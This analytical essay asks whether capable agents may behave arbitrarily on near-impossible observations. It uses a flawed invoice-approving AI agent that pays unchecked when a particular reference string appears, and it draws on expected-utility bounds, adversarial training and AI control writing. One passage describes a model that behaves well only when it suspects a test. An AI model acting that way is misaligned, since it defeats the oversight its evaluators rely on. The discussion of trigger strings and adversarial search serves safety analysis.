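# Is it acceptable for a capable agent to behave arbitrarily on near-impossible observations?

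## Policies, priors and observations that almost never happen

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or software that pays bills. The usual way to judge an agent is by its expected results, which are an average over everything that might happen to it, weighted by probability. An observation that almost never occurs has almost no weight in this average, so an agent can respond to it senselessly, or even destructively, and still score almost as well as the best possible agent. People disagree about whether that is acceptable, especially when someone else can influence what the agent observes.

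Suppose a company lets an AI agent approve its invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the company's orders, then pays it, refuses it or passes it to a person. But a flaw makes the agent pay without checking anything when the reference field holds a particular string of characters. The string appears by chance in one invoice in a billion, and the agent handles a million invoices a year. Each unchecked payment can cost the company at most $10 million, and repairing the flaw costs $200,000. Honest suppliers have no reason to type the string, but a thief who learned of it would have a reason to use it.

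### What a policy covers

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every observation, or history of observations, it could receive. "If the invoice matches an order, pay it; otherwise ask a person" is a small policy. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a series of cycles in which the agent acts, receives a new input from the environment, and uses its policy to choose the next action based on all the actions and inputs so far.

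A policy, by definition, specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on what makes something an agent, describes the simplest form of policy as a giant look-up table, with one row for each sequence and its action. The number of rows grows exponentially with time. An agent that can receive only ten different observations needs ten billion rows to cover every sequence of ten. It will encounter only one of those sequences, and no designer will ever read more than a tiny fraction of the table. Real systems compress the table into a program or a neural network, which computes an action when an input arrives. The compressed rule still returns some action for inputs that nobody thought about. Such an action is arbitrary behaviour because neither training nor planning shaped it. It may turn out good, useless or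 harmful, and the invoice agent's response to the string is harmful.

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent or its designer assigns to observations before making any. A forecast of a 60% chance of rain, which one consults before looking out of the window, is a prior in miniature. To rank acts or whole policies, decision theorists combine the prior with utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

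EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of carrying it is 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella.

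If the chance of rain falls to 0.1, the ranking flips, because leaving the umbrella now scores 9. Worst-case performance is how well a policy does on the input that is worst for it, however unlikely that input is. For leaving the umbrella, it is still 0, because the walker gets soaked if it rains. The gap between expected utility and worst-case performance widens as the bad case becomes rarer. If the bad case has a one-in-a-billion chance and the possible loss is bounded, the action a policy prescribes for it barely affects the policy's expected utility. The invoice agent performs almost perfectly on average, but in its worst case it loses $10 million on a single invoice.

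### Where training data come in

Designers of learning systems seldom write down a prior. They collect examples, and the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs appear during training, serves much the same purpose. For the invoice agent, it might be the mix of invoices the company received over the past five years. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that training usually produces a model that performs well on average over this distribution but can still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI assistant that is generally safe, but for which even one suggestion leading to needless large-scale harm would be a catastrophe. Training for average performance may do little to control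 the probability of such a suggestion.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data, whether by accident or by design. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learned to summarise news articles and then receives a cooking recipe. What counts as "unlike" is partly a choice. In the standard formulation in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a detector gives each input a score and flags everything at or above a threshold that someone has set. The boundary is even vaguer for large language models. Their training text, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out, is a vast and mixed collection from the web, so it is hard to name a topic it leaves out.

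An adversarial example is an input that somebody deliberately constructs to make a model err, often by slightly changing an ordinary input. For example, somebody might alter the pixels in a photograph of a cat too faintly for a person to notice, but enough that a classifier labels it as a lorry. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists domain shifts, rare edge cases and adversarial inputs as situations in which models can make confident mistakes. These causes are separate, but they can produce the same input. An invoice with the fatal string is a rare edge case if a supplier's software happened to generate it, and an adversarial example if a thief typed the same characters.

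### Three things that pass for impossible

"That will never happen" can mean that an event has probability zero, that it has a tiny positive probability, or that it does not occur in the training data. Arguments about rare inputs go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

Probability zero is the strictest of them, and even it doesn't mean impossible. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and considers the proposition that its exact centre hits the vertical line that bisects the board. A strip around that line one hundredth as wide as the board has a probability of one in a hundred and contains the whole line, so the line's probability must be smaller than that. The same argument works for any narrower strip, so the only ordinary number the line's probability can be is zero, even though the dart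 could land there.

Some philosophers dislike this result and defend regularity, the principle that only impossible events may have probability zero. They usually do this with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Easwaran argues that infinitesimals add distinctions that no one's beliefs contain, and Hajek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, also rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality. According to *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, probabilities that obey the principle can change when one shifts or rotates the set of outcomes, which is awkward for physical chances. The dispute continues in recent work such as Thong's *Not staying regular?* (2025).

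An event to which an agent assigns probability exactly zero, called a null event, does not affect how the agent ranks plans. Zero times any finite loss is zero, so two plans that differ only in that event rank equally, even if one is sensible and the other is mad. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, built this into his definition. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain in *On rereading Savage* that an event is null for a decision-maker if all acts are equivalent to that person under it. They give the example of someone who has no preference about what becomes of his wealth after his death and does not care to write a will. In Savage's system, every life-threatening event is null for him, even though he knows he can die.

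The other odd feature concerns learning. The textbook rule for revising a belief in A after observing B is

P(A, given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

and when P(B) is zero the rule asks for a division by zero. An agent that relies on it has no instructions for what to believe next. Alternatives exist. Easwaran points to Karl Popper's proposal, which takes conditional probability as the basic notion and so leaves it defined even after an event of probability zero.

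A near-impossible observation, by contrast, has a negligible but positive probability under the prior, like the one in a billion of the reference string. It therefore stays in the expected-utility sum with a small weight, and the textbook rule for learning from it still works. How much it matters also depends on how often the agent acts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that language models are now used so widely that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent after release. An observation with a tiny probability also need not look strange. If invoice references were nine random digits, every invoice would carry a string with a probability of exactly one in a billion, and the agent would process a million such strings a year without incident.

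Something absent from the training data may still be common in the world. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) demonstrates this with a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by the language model GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so the training data contains essentially no misspelt words. The experimenters then added typos to a varying share of the words. The resulting texts are unlike anything the model was trained on, but typos are common in everyday email. Conversely, a designer who knew about the fatal reference string could put it into the training data a thousand times, and it would still turn up by chance in only one real invoice in a billion.

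### Whose probability

A tiny positive probability may be the agent's prior, the designer's estimate or the real frequency in the world, and these can differ. Hutter allows for the difference. The probabilities that govern an agent's environment in his account may describe an environment that really behaves randomly, or a fixed one about which the agent has only partial information.

The agent's prior consists of its degrees of belief. On the orthodox version of this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes it, rationality requires only that these degrees obey the laws of probability and that the agent revise them by the rule above. An agent can do both and still be wildly wrong about how often something happens. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the view, set a further standard. He asked how confident a person who habitually concludes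 that yellow toadstools are unwholesome should be about any given one, and answered that the best degree of belief will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This match between belief and frequency is now called calibration.

The designer's estimate usually comes from tests, which are poor at measuring very small probabilities. If a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, then n random trials will almost always show it zero times. Wu and Hilton observe that such a result cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller. If an agent handles ten thousand test invoices without misbehaving, that is good evidence that it misbehaves on fewer than one invoice in a hundred, but almost no evidence about whether it misbehaves on one in a billion.

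The real frequency is also hard to define. In a year of a million invoices, the string's share is either zero or at least one in a million, so a frequency of one in a billion must refer to a longer run, actual or imagined, under the same conditions. Much of the dispute is about those conditions. The one-in-a-billion figure describes how often the string turns up by chance, while nobody is trying to produce it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the flaw is dangerous and both have correct numbers. The one who calls it harmless may be taking the probability from the agent's prior or the designer's test log, while the one who calls it dangerous may be thinking of how often the string will arrive once people know about the flaw.

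### Three positions and three standards

One position is that arbitrary behaviour on near-impossible observations is harmless because the expected loss is close to zero. Another is that an agent must behave sensibly on any input an opponent can supply, however improbable that input was beforehand. A third is that a near-impossible observation should make the agent doubt its own model. On this view, if the invoice agent sees something its prior all but ruled out, it should suspect that it has misunderstood where its invoices come from.

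A careful version of the demand for sensible behaviour on whatever an opponent can supply has limits. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An episode should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. This excuses an agent that goes astray on inputs no world could produce, but not the invoice agent, since an approver of invoices should be able to handle an unusual string in a reference field. Christiano also assumes that some policy never makes a catastrophic decision, whatever the environment does. A reader's comment on the essay calls this a strong assumption,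 because if the judge looks only at outcomes, an environment could produce a disaster regardless of what the agent did. The standard therefore makes most sense as a test of decisions.

People also disagree about what "acceptable" means. It can mean rational for the agent, and expected utility is the natural standard for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to given ends. The entry also lists challenges to the theory, two of which, unbounded value and risk aversion, bear directly on rare disasters. Unbounded losses don't arise in the invoice case because losses there are capped at $10 million.

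"Acceptable" can also mean good enough for the designer, who has a limited budget and other flaws to fix, so a $200,000 repair competes with other uses of the money. Or it can mean safe for the people who bear the loss and had no part in the choice. Savage's man without a will can rationally ignore what happens after his death, but his heirs may not want him to. In the invoice case, the company both pays for the repair and suffers the theft, so the designer's standard and the victim's nearly coincide. If the agent paid from its clients' accounts, the clients would suffer the theft and the two standards would differ.

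## The argument that behaviour on very improbable inputs does not matter

People who think senseless behaviour on near-impossible observations is harmless can prove most of their case in a few lines. Suppose two policies are identical until some event E happens, and may differ in any way afterwards. Let ε be the probability of E, and let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities. The expected utilities of the two policies then differ by at most ε × L, however bad one policy's actions are after E.

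### Deriving the bound

The proof depends on both policies reaching E equally often. The agent's first observation arrives before it has acted, so its probability is the same under both policies. If that observation is not E, both policies take the same action, so the next observation is also equally probable under both. The same reasoning applies to each cycle until E happens or the run ends. What a policy would do after E therefore cannot change the chance of reaching E, provided the environment responds only to actions the agent has actually taken. A careful invoice agent and the flawed one receive the fatal string equally often, as long as whoever sends the invoices knows nothing about how the agent would respond to it.

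Each policy's expected utility splits into two parts:

EU(policy) = (1 − ε) × (average utility if E does not happen) + ε × (average utility if E happens)

The first part is the same for both policies, because they act identically when E does not happen. Subtracting one from the other leaves

EU(first) − EU(second) = ε × (difference between their average utilities if E happens)

The bound holds because two averages of utilities can differ by at most L. A designer can therefore take the best possible policy, replace its response to E with anything at all, and still have a policy within ε × L of the best. The bound cannot be tightened without more information, because the gap is exactly ε × L if one policy always gets the best outcome after E and the other always gets the worst.

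Cryptographers often use the same inequality in security proofs. Shoup (2004) calls it the Difference Lemma in the tutorial *Sequences of Games*: if two processes run identically unless a failure event F occurs, the probability of any given result differs between them by at most the probability of F. This is the bound above with utilities of 0 and 1.

A version of the argument from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, adds that ignorance does not last if it matters. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) considers an agent that knows only some of the states its environment can be in. On a scale from 0 to 1, a policy's real value is at least its value in a model built from the known states, minus the probability of escaping to an unknown one. The agent's ignorance can therefore lower the policy's value substantially only if that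 probability is high, in which case the agent will soon visit the unknown states often enough to learn them.

For the invoice agent, ε is one in a billion and L is $10 million, so the flaw costs at most one cent per invoice on average. At a million invoices a year, that is at most $10,000, the same as a bug that overpays one invoice in a hundred by a dollar. The repair costs $200,000, so it is not worth making for a single year of use. Over twenty years, it would break even only if every unchecked payment cost the company the full $10 million. The string would appear in only about one year in a thousand. Anyone who wants the repair has to explain why the company should not spend the money on problems that occur every day.

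The margin is narrower than it seems from the one-in-a-billion figure, though. A single fatal payment costs fifty times as much as the repair, so the repair pays for itself within a year if the chance of such a payment that year exceeds about 2%, which would happen if the string appeared in one invoice in fifty million. The calculation also assumes that utility is proportional to money. That is reasonable for a company that could absorb a $10 million loss, but if the loss would bankrupt the company, it is worse than a thousand losses of $10,000.

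### Events with no weight at all

The most a designer should give up for sensible behaviour after E shrinks as ε does, and is zero when ε is zero. Savage's null events are this limiting case. Siniscalchi (2020), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, points out that standard expected-utility theory treats a complete surprise as a null event, and that such events "literally do not influence choices or plans".

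Siniscalchi illustrates this with an imaginary Apple that is deciding whether to invest in foldable screens and is certain that no competitor will succeed with them. Apple could do nothing, invest only if Samsung brings out a foldable phone, or invest regardless. These plans are worth 0, 0 and −1 if no competitor succeeds, and −5, −2 and 0 if Samsung produces a foldable phone and then a foldable tablet. Because Apple gives Samsung's success a probability of zero, expected utility ranks the first two plans equally, despite the difference of 3 between them, and puts the third last. Siniscalchi uses the example to motivate a rival theory, structural rationality, in which surprises do affect plans.

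Even some who accept the general approach think this indifference goes too far. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty*, point out that expected-utility theory lets an agent choose a weakly dominated act, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If the fatal string had probability zero, an agent following the theory would be indifferent between leaving the flaw in place and removing it for free. The paper replaces the single prior with a ranked list of priors and uses a lower one only to break ties left by those above it. Its example is a die that is infinitely more likely to land on its side than on an edge, and infinitely more likely to land on an edge than on a corner.

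Defenders of the harmless view can accept this amendment with almost no change to their position. A lower-ranked prior only breaks ties, so it can justify a repair that uses no resources, but never one that uses any. The amendment isn't needed for near-impossible observations. Because their probability is positive, expected utility already favours a repair that uses no resources, and it also favours one that does, as long as those resources are worth less than the expected loss the repair prevents.

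### Rare inconsistencies cost little

An agent that behaves arbitrarily after a rare event may also revise its beliefs arbitrarily, breaking Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on observations. The traditional penalty for this is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but together lose it money whatever happens. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, calculates how much the agent can lose this way when it breaks the rule only rarely.

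An agent sometimes has good reason to break Bayes' rule. Someone certain that a coin is fair must, under the rule, still expect heads half the time after a hundred heads in a row. A prior that allows for biased coins solves that problem, but if the coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, this person will become ever more convinced that it is fair and that each toss is independent of the last. One could add alternation to the prior too, but nobody can list in advance every pattern that would change their mind. Weinstein therefore lets the agent start with a simple model and replace it when the data look too strange, and calls the replacement a paradigm shift.

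Let α be the probability the agent initially assigns to ever going through a paradigm shift. Weinstein proves that the sure loss from any Dutch book is at most α times the largest amount the agent stands to win or lose on bets made after a shift. If α is 5% and the agent never stands to win or lose more than $100 on those bets, no Dutch book can guarantee a loss of more than $5.

The proof resembles the derivation of ε × L. The bets the agent accepts before any shift have an expected payoff of at least zero under its initial beliefs, because until then it has followed Bayes' rule. Bets it accepts after a shift win or lose money only in histories that contain a shift, and those histories have a total probability of α. The expected loss on all the bets together is therefore at most α times the stakes. A certain loss cannot exceed the expected loss, so it has the same limit.

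The result assumes a finite number of periods, a finite set of possible observations and an agent that accepts any bet whose expected payoff is not negative, so it is not averse to risk. Weinstein also assumes throughout that the agent gives every sequence of observations a positive probability, although the main results do not directly use this. The value of α comes from the agent's own prior, which may be wrong about how often shifts will happen.

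The larger limitation is that the result concerns only guaranteed losses. Weinstein notes that very large losses in particular circumstances may be imprudent, but that an agent can consistently tolerate them if it strongly believes those circumstances are unlikely. The invoice agent's $10 million payment is such a loss. Weinstein's theorem therefore helps to show that an agent can be nearly rational by its own beliefs while behaving strangely on rare occasions, but it does not protect whoever bears the loss.

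Weinstein also warns against judging improbable events one at a time, a mistake that would undermine the ε × L bound just as badly. He raises this objection to a model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which people follow Bayes' rule after events above some threshold of probability and may revise their beliefs arbitrarily after events below it. It may be certain that some event below the threshold will occur. Any particular sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in 10^30, so a person who adopts a new model after any sequence that improbable will do so every time, which makes α equal to 1. For the same reason, ε has to be the total probability of all the situations in which a policy behaves senselessly. If the invoice agent had a million fatal strings, each with a chance of one in a billion, it would misbehave on one invoice in a thousand, at a cost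 of up to $10,000 per invoice.

An agent can limit the overall chance of a shift without foreseeing every shift. Weinstein proposes that when the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it should specify which later observations would make it change its model. It then adds up the probabilities of those observations, each calculated when it plans. If the sum stays below α along every possible history, the overall chance of a shift also stays below α.

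### No room for every situation

Another defence is that arbitrary behaviour in some situations is unavoidable, because no agent can store a considered response to every situation. Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (*AI Magazine*, 1989) criticises proposals to work out an agent's response to every situation in advance and store the results. His "universal plan" is in effect a policy made up of actions the agent can carry out immediately. An agent with n on-off sensors faces 2^n situations if every combination of readings can occur. That is about a billion for 30 sensors and more than 10^30 for 100.

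Compressing the table does not help in general. Ginsberg imagines storing the plan as a circuit of g logic gates that controls a on-off actuators, and compares two counts:

number of possible plans = (2^a)^(2^n)

number of possible circuits ≤ 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

The second line allows for 16 types of gate and every way of wiring them together. Each circuit encodes only one plan, so there are enough circuits to cover every plan only if the number of gates is on the order of 2^n. Even a circuit that only decides whether to act needs about as many gates.

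Ginsberg grants that an agent can plan for every reasonably likely contingency, and "even for all the vaguely likely ones". For anything less likely, it must either replan when the situation arises or remain limited by decisions its designers made earlier. A chess player who attacks the opponent's queen can expect it to move away and plan from there. If the opponent leaves it where it is, the player can assume that capturing it will win the game. A universal plan would need a detailed continuation for that case too.

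If Ginsberg's count applied to every useful task, demanding sensible behaviour everywhere would rule out every capable agent. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), a reply in the same issue, argues that the count applies only to arbitrary functions. Ginsberg's reasoning would also show that vision is impossible, since the work would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small system can exploit.

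Chapman's demonstration was a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of labelled blocks. Ginsberg had argued that stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" was too hard for a universal plan, because the blocks have more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements. Chapman ran Blockhead with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10^56) arrangements, and reports that it acts correctly in every one with a central circuit of 152 gates. It can do this because it ignores almost everything about the arrangement. For example, to dig out a block, it moves whatever lies on top to the table without checking what it is. The gate count leaves out a separate vision system, which kept track of a few points of interest and read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Chapman concedes that Pengi, a more ambitious program he had written with Phil Agre, could not detect certain kinds of novel situation.

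Still, Blockhead greatly weakens the argument from limited capacity. It has a sensible response to all of its 10^56 arrangements, though it will only ever encounter a tiny fraction of them. Designers cannot consider every situation separately, but a compact rule can still handle the rare ones correctly. For example, "Pay only if the invoice matches an order" covers every string that anyone could type into the reference field. Lack of space does not excuse the flawed agent, because its program needs an extra instruction for the fatal string and would therefore be slightly longer than a sound agent's.

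Limited capacity is a better excuse when the right response depends on many details at once. Ginsberg's example is a person stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving them. The person might carry two blocks at a time or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice depends partly on whose baby it is.

The other participants in the exchange took less extreme positions. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends storing reactions to whole classes of situations, which uses more memory so that the agent can respond faster. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some, and says that Chapman appears to accept the distinction. A cache doesn't specify what the agent should do in the situations it omits, and near-impossible situations are the obvious ones to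 omit.

More recent essays use the size of lookup tables to examine what an agent's performance reveals about its inner workings. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes testing a black box on a hundred inputs, each a billion bits long, with outputs of the same length. An uncompressed table of them all would take up 200 billion bits. Compression can shrink the entries, but the table still grows with their number, whereas a program that computes the answers stays the same length. A short program that answers enough inputs correctly therefore cannot be a table, though it may compute a different function that agrees with the intended one on every input in the test. A comment by the essay's author adds that there are more sentences one could give a large language model than the model could store. A table might return an error, or do something worse, if it received an input it lacked.

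High performance alone does not rule out a lookup table. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that, for any policy that performs well, there could be a table that produces the same behaviour. The essay suggests excluding tables either by limiting the length of a policy's description or by requiring good results across a larger class of environments, where a finite table would run out of rows. It leaves open whether the remaining policies must contain anything like a model of the world and a planner.

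A high expected score is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour on near-impossible observations. This also follows from the ε × L bound, because behaviour that can barely lower the score is hard to detect from it. Someone who thinks such behaviour is harmless can consistently accept this, but a designer who cares about the rare cases cannot take an excellent average score as evidence that the agent handles them well.

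### Conditions for the argument

The bound is a theorem, so anyone who thinks the invoice company should repair the flaw has to dispute one of the bound's assumptions or the numbers used in it. There are four main ways to do this.

The argument requires losses to be bounded. If L is infinite, the bound sets no limit, and if L is enormous, the product can still be large. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 trillion on each invoice is an expected loss of $10,000 per invoice. Designers can sometimes lower L by capping payments or adding a fallback, a safe default such as stopping or asking a person. Evidence on how well such measures work appears below, along with methods for checking behaviour on rare inputs.

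The argument requires an accurate prior. The calculation is valid for any prior, but an agent that uses its own learns only how much it expects to lose. If it estimated a frequency of one in a billion when the real frequency was one in ten million, a repair that would pay for itself within months would look like a waste of money. Ten thousand clean test invoices would not be enough to distinguish between the two frequencies. The later evidence on unusual inputs that arise by accident tests whether the prior is accurate, as do methods for estimating very small probabilities. A further argument is that receiving a near-impossible observation is itself a sign that the prior was wrong.

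The argument also requires that there be few enough trials. If a thousand companies ran the same invoice agent, they would together expect about one fatal string a year, and a single $200,000 repair could fix the agent for all of them. Evidence from very widely used language models is relevant here, because they produce rare outputs even without an opponent.

Finally, the argument requires that nobody's choices change the probability of E. The derivation relied on the environment responding only to actions the agent has taken. A thief who has read the invoice agent's code responds to what the agent would do, and sends the string to the flawed agent but not to the careful one. The two policies then no longer reach E equally often, so the first step of the proof fails. In games, the agent's own plans can also change the probability of E, because other players act on how they expect it to respond.

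Cryptographers still use the inequality when they face attackers, because they include the attacker in the calculation. In Shoup's account, F may be the event that the attacker forges a message's authentication code, and the proof has to show that F remains improbable for every efficient attacker. If the invoice company could show the same for its fatal string, it could safely leave the flaw alone. Experiments with image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models test whether opponents can find such inputs, and with how much effort.

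## The argument that an opponent makes improbable inputs likely

When somebody is trying to make an agent misbehave, the difficulty of finding an input that works matters much more than how often a random input would. Christiano therefore proposes to measure a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, meaning roughly that it fails to do even approximately what people want. He argues that if finding such an input is exponentially hard, nobody will encounter one in practice.

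There is no single measure of how hard the fatal string is to find, since it may be hard for a thief who can only send invoices and easy for one who has read the agent's code. Christiano accepts this, but wants improvements that multiply the difficulty, however it is measured. If finding a bad input takes an hour and each improvement doubles the time, thirty improvements raise it to about a billion hours, or 120,000 years. If each improvement only adds an hour, thirty of them raise it to 31 hours.

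He also wants improvements that work even if nobody finds the flaws, because the opponent may be cleverer than the designer. One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". He suggested splitting every message into small pieces and giving each piece to a separate copy of the agent, so that no copy would see the whole phrase. He later added that this method cannot work on its own.

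### How selection defeats the bound

The ε × L bound uses the probability of E under the prior. Suppose that deployment changes the probabilities, but makes no input more than K times as likely as it was under the prior. Adding up the inputs that belong to E gives

P(E in deployment) ≤ K × ε

so misbehaving after E costs at most K × ε × L on average. If the company takes on suppliers whose software produces odd references, K might be 10, and the flaw would then cost at most ten cents per invoice instead of one. Someone who considers the flaw harmless has no reason to worry about a K of that size.

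A thief who knows the string can raise K above 10. The thief's invoice contains the string with probability 1, so K is 1/ε and K × ε × L equals L. Making the string rarer does not help, because K rises by the same factor as ε falls.

For a string with a chance of one in a billion, K is a billion, or about 2^30. The thief has applied about 30 bits of selection, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. That is very little information, since four characters of ordinary computer text take up 32 bits.

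The thief doesn't need to send many invoices either. If one invoice in a million comes from a thief who uses the string, the string's overall frequency rises from one in a billion to about one in a million. K is then only about 1,000, but the expected loss is about $10 per invoice, or $10 million a year.

The company doesn't know whether such a thief exists, so it has to estimate how likely one is. If a supplier who learns the string uses it once, the repair pays for itself within a year when the chance that some supplier learns it is above about 2%, the same threshold as before. With 500 suppliers, a chance of one in 25,000 for each is enough to reach that threshold.

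A thief who succeeds once will probably try again, which further lowers the probability at which the repair pays for itself. *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, considers a learner that receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. On average, it makes 99 bad decisions before someone corrects one. If auditors check 1% of invoices and nobody else notices the thefts, the company can lose up to $1 billion before it catches the thief. That lowers the break-even probability to about one in 5,000.

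All of this is consistent with expected-utility theory, because a designer can include thieves in the prior, as cryptographers include attackers in their proofs. In practice, though, it is hard to estimate the chance that someone will find the string. Past invoices are almost no help, because the company would see ten years without a theft whether the string is hard to find or a thief will find it next week.

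### Rare inputs that are easy to find

Suppose the fatal string has 20 characters. The basic computer alphabet has 95 printable characters, so there are 95^20, or about 3.6 × 10^39, such strings. An opponent who tries a billion of them a second, and learns only whether the whole string is right, could need about 10^23 years to find it.

Now suppose the opponent can confirm each character separately. Each takes at most 95 tries, so all 20 take at most 20 × 95 = 1,900. The feedback has changed, but the string is exactly as improbable as before. If the invoice agent's fatal string were nine digits, the same change would reduce the search from as many as a billion tries to at most 90. An agent could give this kind of feedback by accident, for example by taking slightly longer to answer when more digits match.

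The probability of drawing a bad input limits how hard one is to find. If that probability is ε, an opponent who can draw random inputs and recognise success needs about 1/ε tries on average, however little else they know. A bad input can therefore be hard to find only if it is rare, and even a rare one may be easy to find. For example, twenty zeros are as improbable as any other reference under a prior that treats all strings alike, but a thief might well try them first.

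Even the limit of 1/ε offers less protection than it seems to, because a thief with a copy of the agent could test 1,000 invoices a second in private and get through a billion in twelve days. Somebody would surely notice a supplier who sent the company a billion invoices, since that is a thousand years of its business.

A good password is both improbable and hard to find. A bank's website gives anyone who types one particular string access to an account, and nobody regards that as a defect. The owner chose the string at random, the site confirms only a complete match, and a few wrong guesses lock the account. So an input that leads to disaster can be acceptable under the security position, provided that opponents cannot find it. The fatal reference string might be as safe as a password if nobody could read the agent's code, copy the agent or confirm part of a guess, but the company did not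 choose the string and does not know who has seen it.

How much the opponent knows is therefore part of the measurement. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* discusses the case where one AI system may exploit another that helps train or supervise it. The first system may know only in general terms how the helper evaluates things (a "black box"), be able to query it (a "grey box"), or have its full code and internal settings (a "white box"). The essay warns against relying on secrecy, because human researchers have successfully attacked many black boxes and a superintelligent system might be more inventive.

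The essay adds that even superintelligent systems would not be omnipotent, and that the "adversary" may just be a fairly stupid optimisation process. Training is such a process. If a helper scores a system's answers and training adjusts the system to raise the scores, training will push the system towards any answer that wrongly earns a high score. This search for high scores can reach an input that random sampling would almost never produce, so K can be large even when nobody is hostile.

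### Good on average and never catastrophic

In Christiano's problem of learning with catastrophes, the goal is a policy that does well in ordinary cases and makes no catastrophic decision in any case. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each of a series of episodes. During training, the designer can show any sequence of observations and actions to a judge, who decides whether it is catastrophic. The designer can invent these sequences, so this checking can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

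Once the agent is acting, it has no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. The quality of a training method depends on the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. The standard for the reward is the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. An invoice agent that refused every invoice would never pay a thief, but it would fall far short of this standard.

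With unlimited computing power, the problem is easy. Before each episode, the designer runs the agent in every possible environment. Whenever the agent causes a catastrophe, the designer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. If the agent is a competent learner, this process ends, because the number of corrections cannot much exceed the number the agent needs to learn a safe policy.

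But the number of environments grows exponentially, so nobody can search them all. The obvious substitute is adversarial training, in which a second system looks for failures and the agent trains on those it finds. The guarantee from this training is only as good as the search. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then reach the 24th, and an opponent with a thousand times as much computing power could find ten more. The Alignment Research Center has a related worry about a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. If the model is rarely enough wrong about whether it is being tested, adversarial training would probably never find an input that reveals the problem.

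Christiano distinguishes failures in which a system behaves erratically on new inputs from failures in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Erratic failures can be serious, since an attacker can exploit them like holes in ordinary software, but he thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them all in the worst case. He worries more about competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which he thinks designers may be able to rule out.

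His reason is that training makes a system intelligent only by improving what it does on the training data, so a part of the system that never does anything on that data has had no chance to become intelligent. An arbitrary response that training never shaped should therefore be clumsy, and is dangerous mainly when a capable person has chosen the input. The invoice agent fits this description because it has no plan to rob the company and all the intelligence comes from the thief.

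An error can also do great damage without an opponent if the structure of a task keeps leading back to it. In *Handling adversarial errors*, someone asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, they ask the same question about each half of the range and see whether the three answers are consistent. Then they choose one half at random and repeat the process until a single number is left, which they check by hand. An AI that passed every possible check would have to be right about every range.

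But suppose the AI wrongly believes that 1 is prime and is right about every other number. Its error rate on single numbers is only about one in 8,000, yet its answer to the original question will always be wrong. The checks will reach the number 1 in about the same fraction of runs, so the AI will give the wrong answer thousands of times, on average, before anyone corrects it.

The essay lists three possible responses: give up learning from labelled examples, understand it far better, or build systems that can survive a few errors at the worst possible moments. It argues for the third, because this kind of learning works too well to abandon and nobody knows how to control when a learner makes errors. It acknowledges that some systems may work in practice even though badly timed errors would ruin them, but argues that a designer who relies on such a system should be able to name an assumption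 that rules out the bad timing.

### Planning for the worst case

The simplest way to take opponents seriously is minimax choice, which means picking the policy whose worst case is best:

choose the policy that maximises (the lowest utility over all possible inputs)

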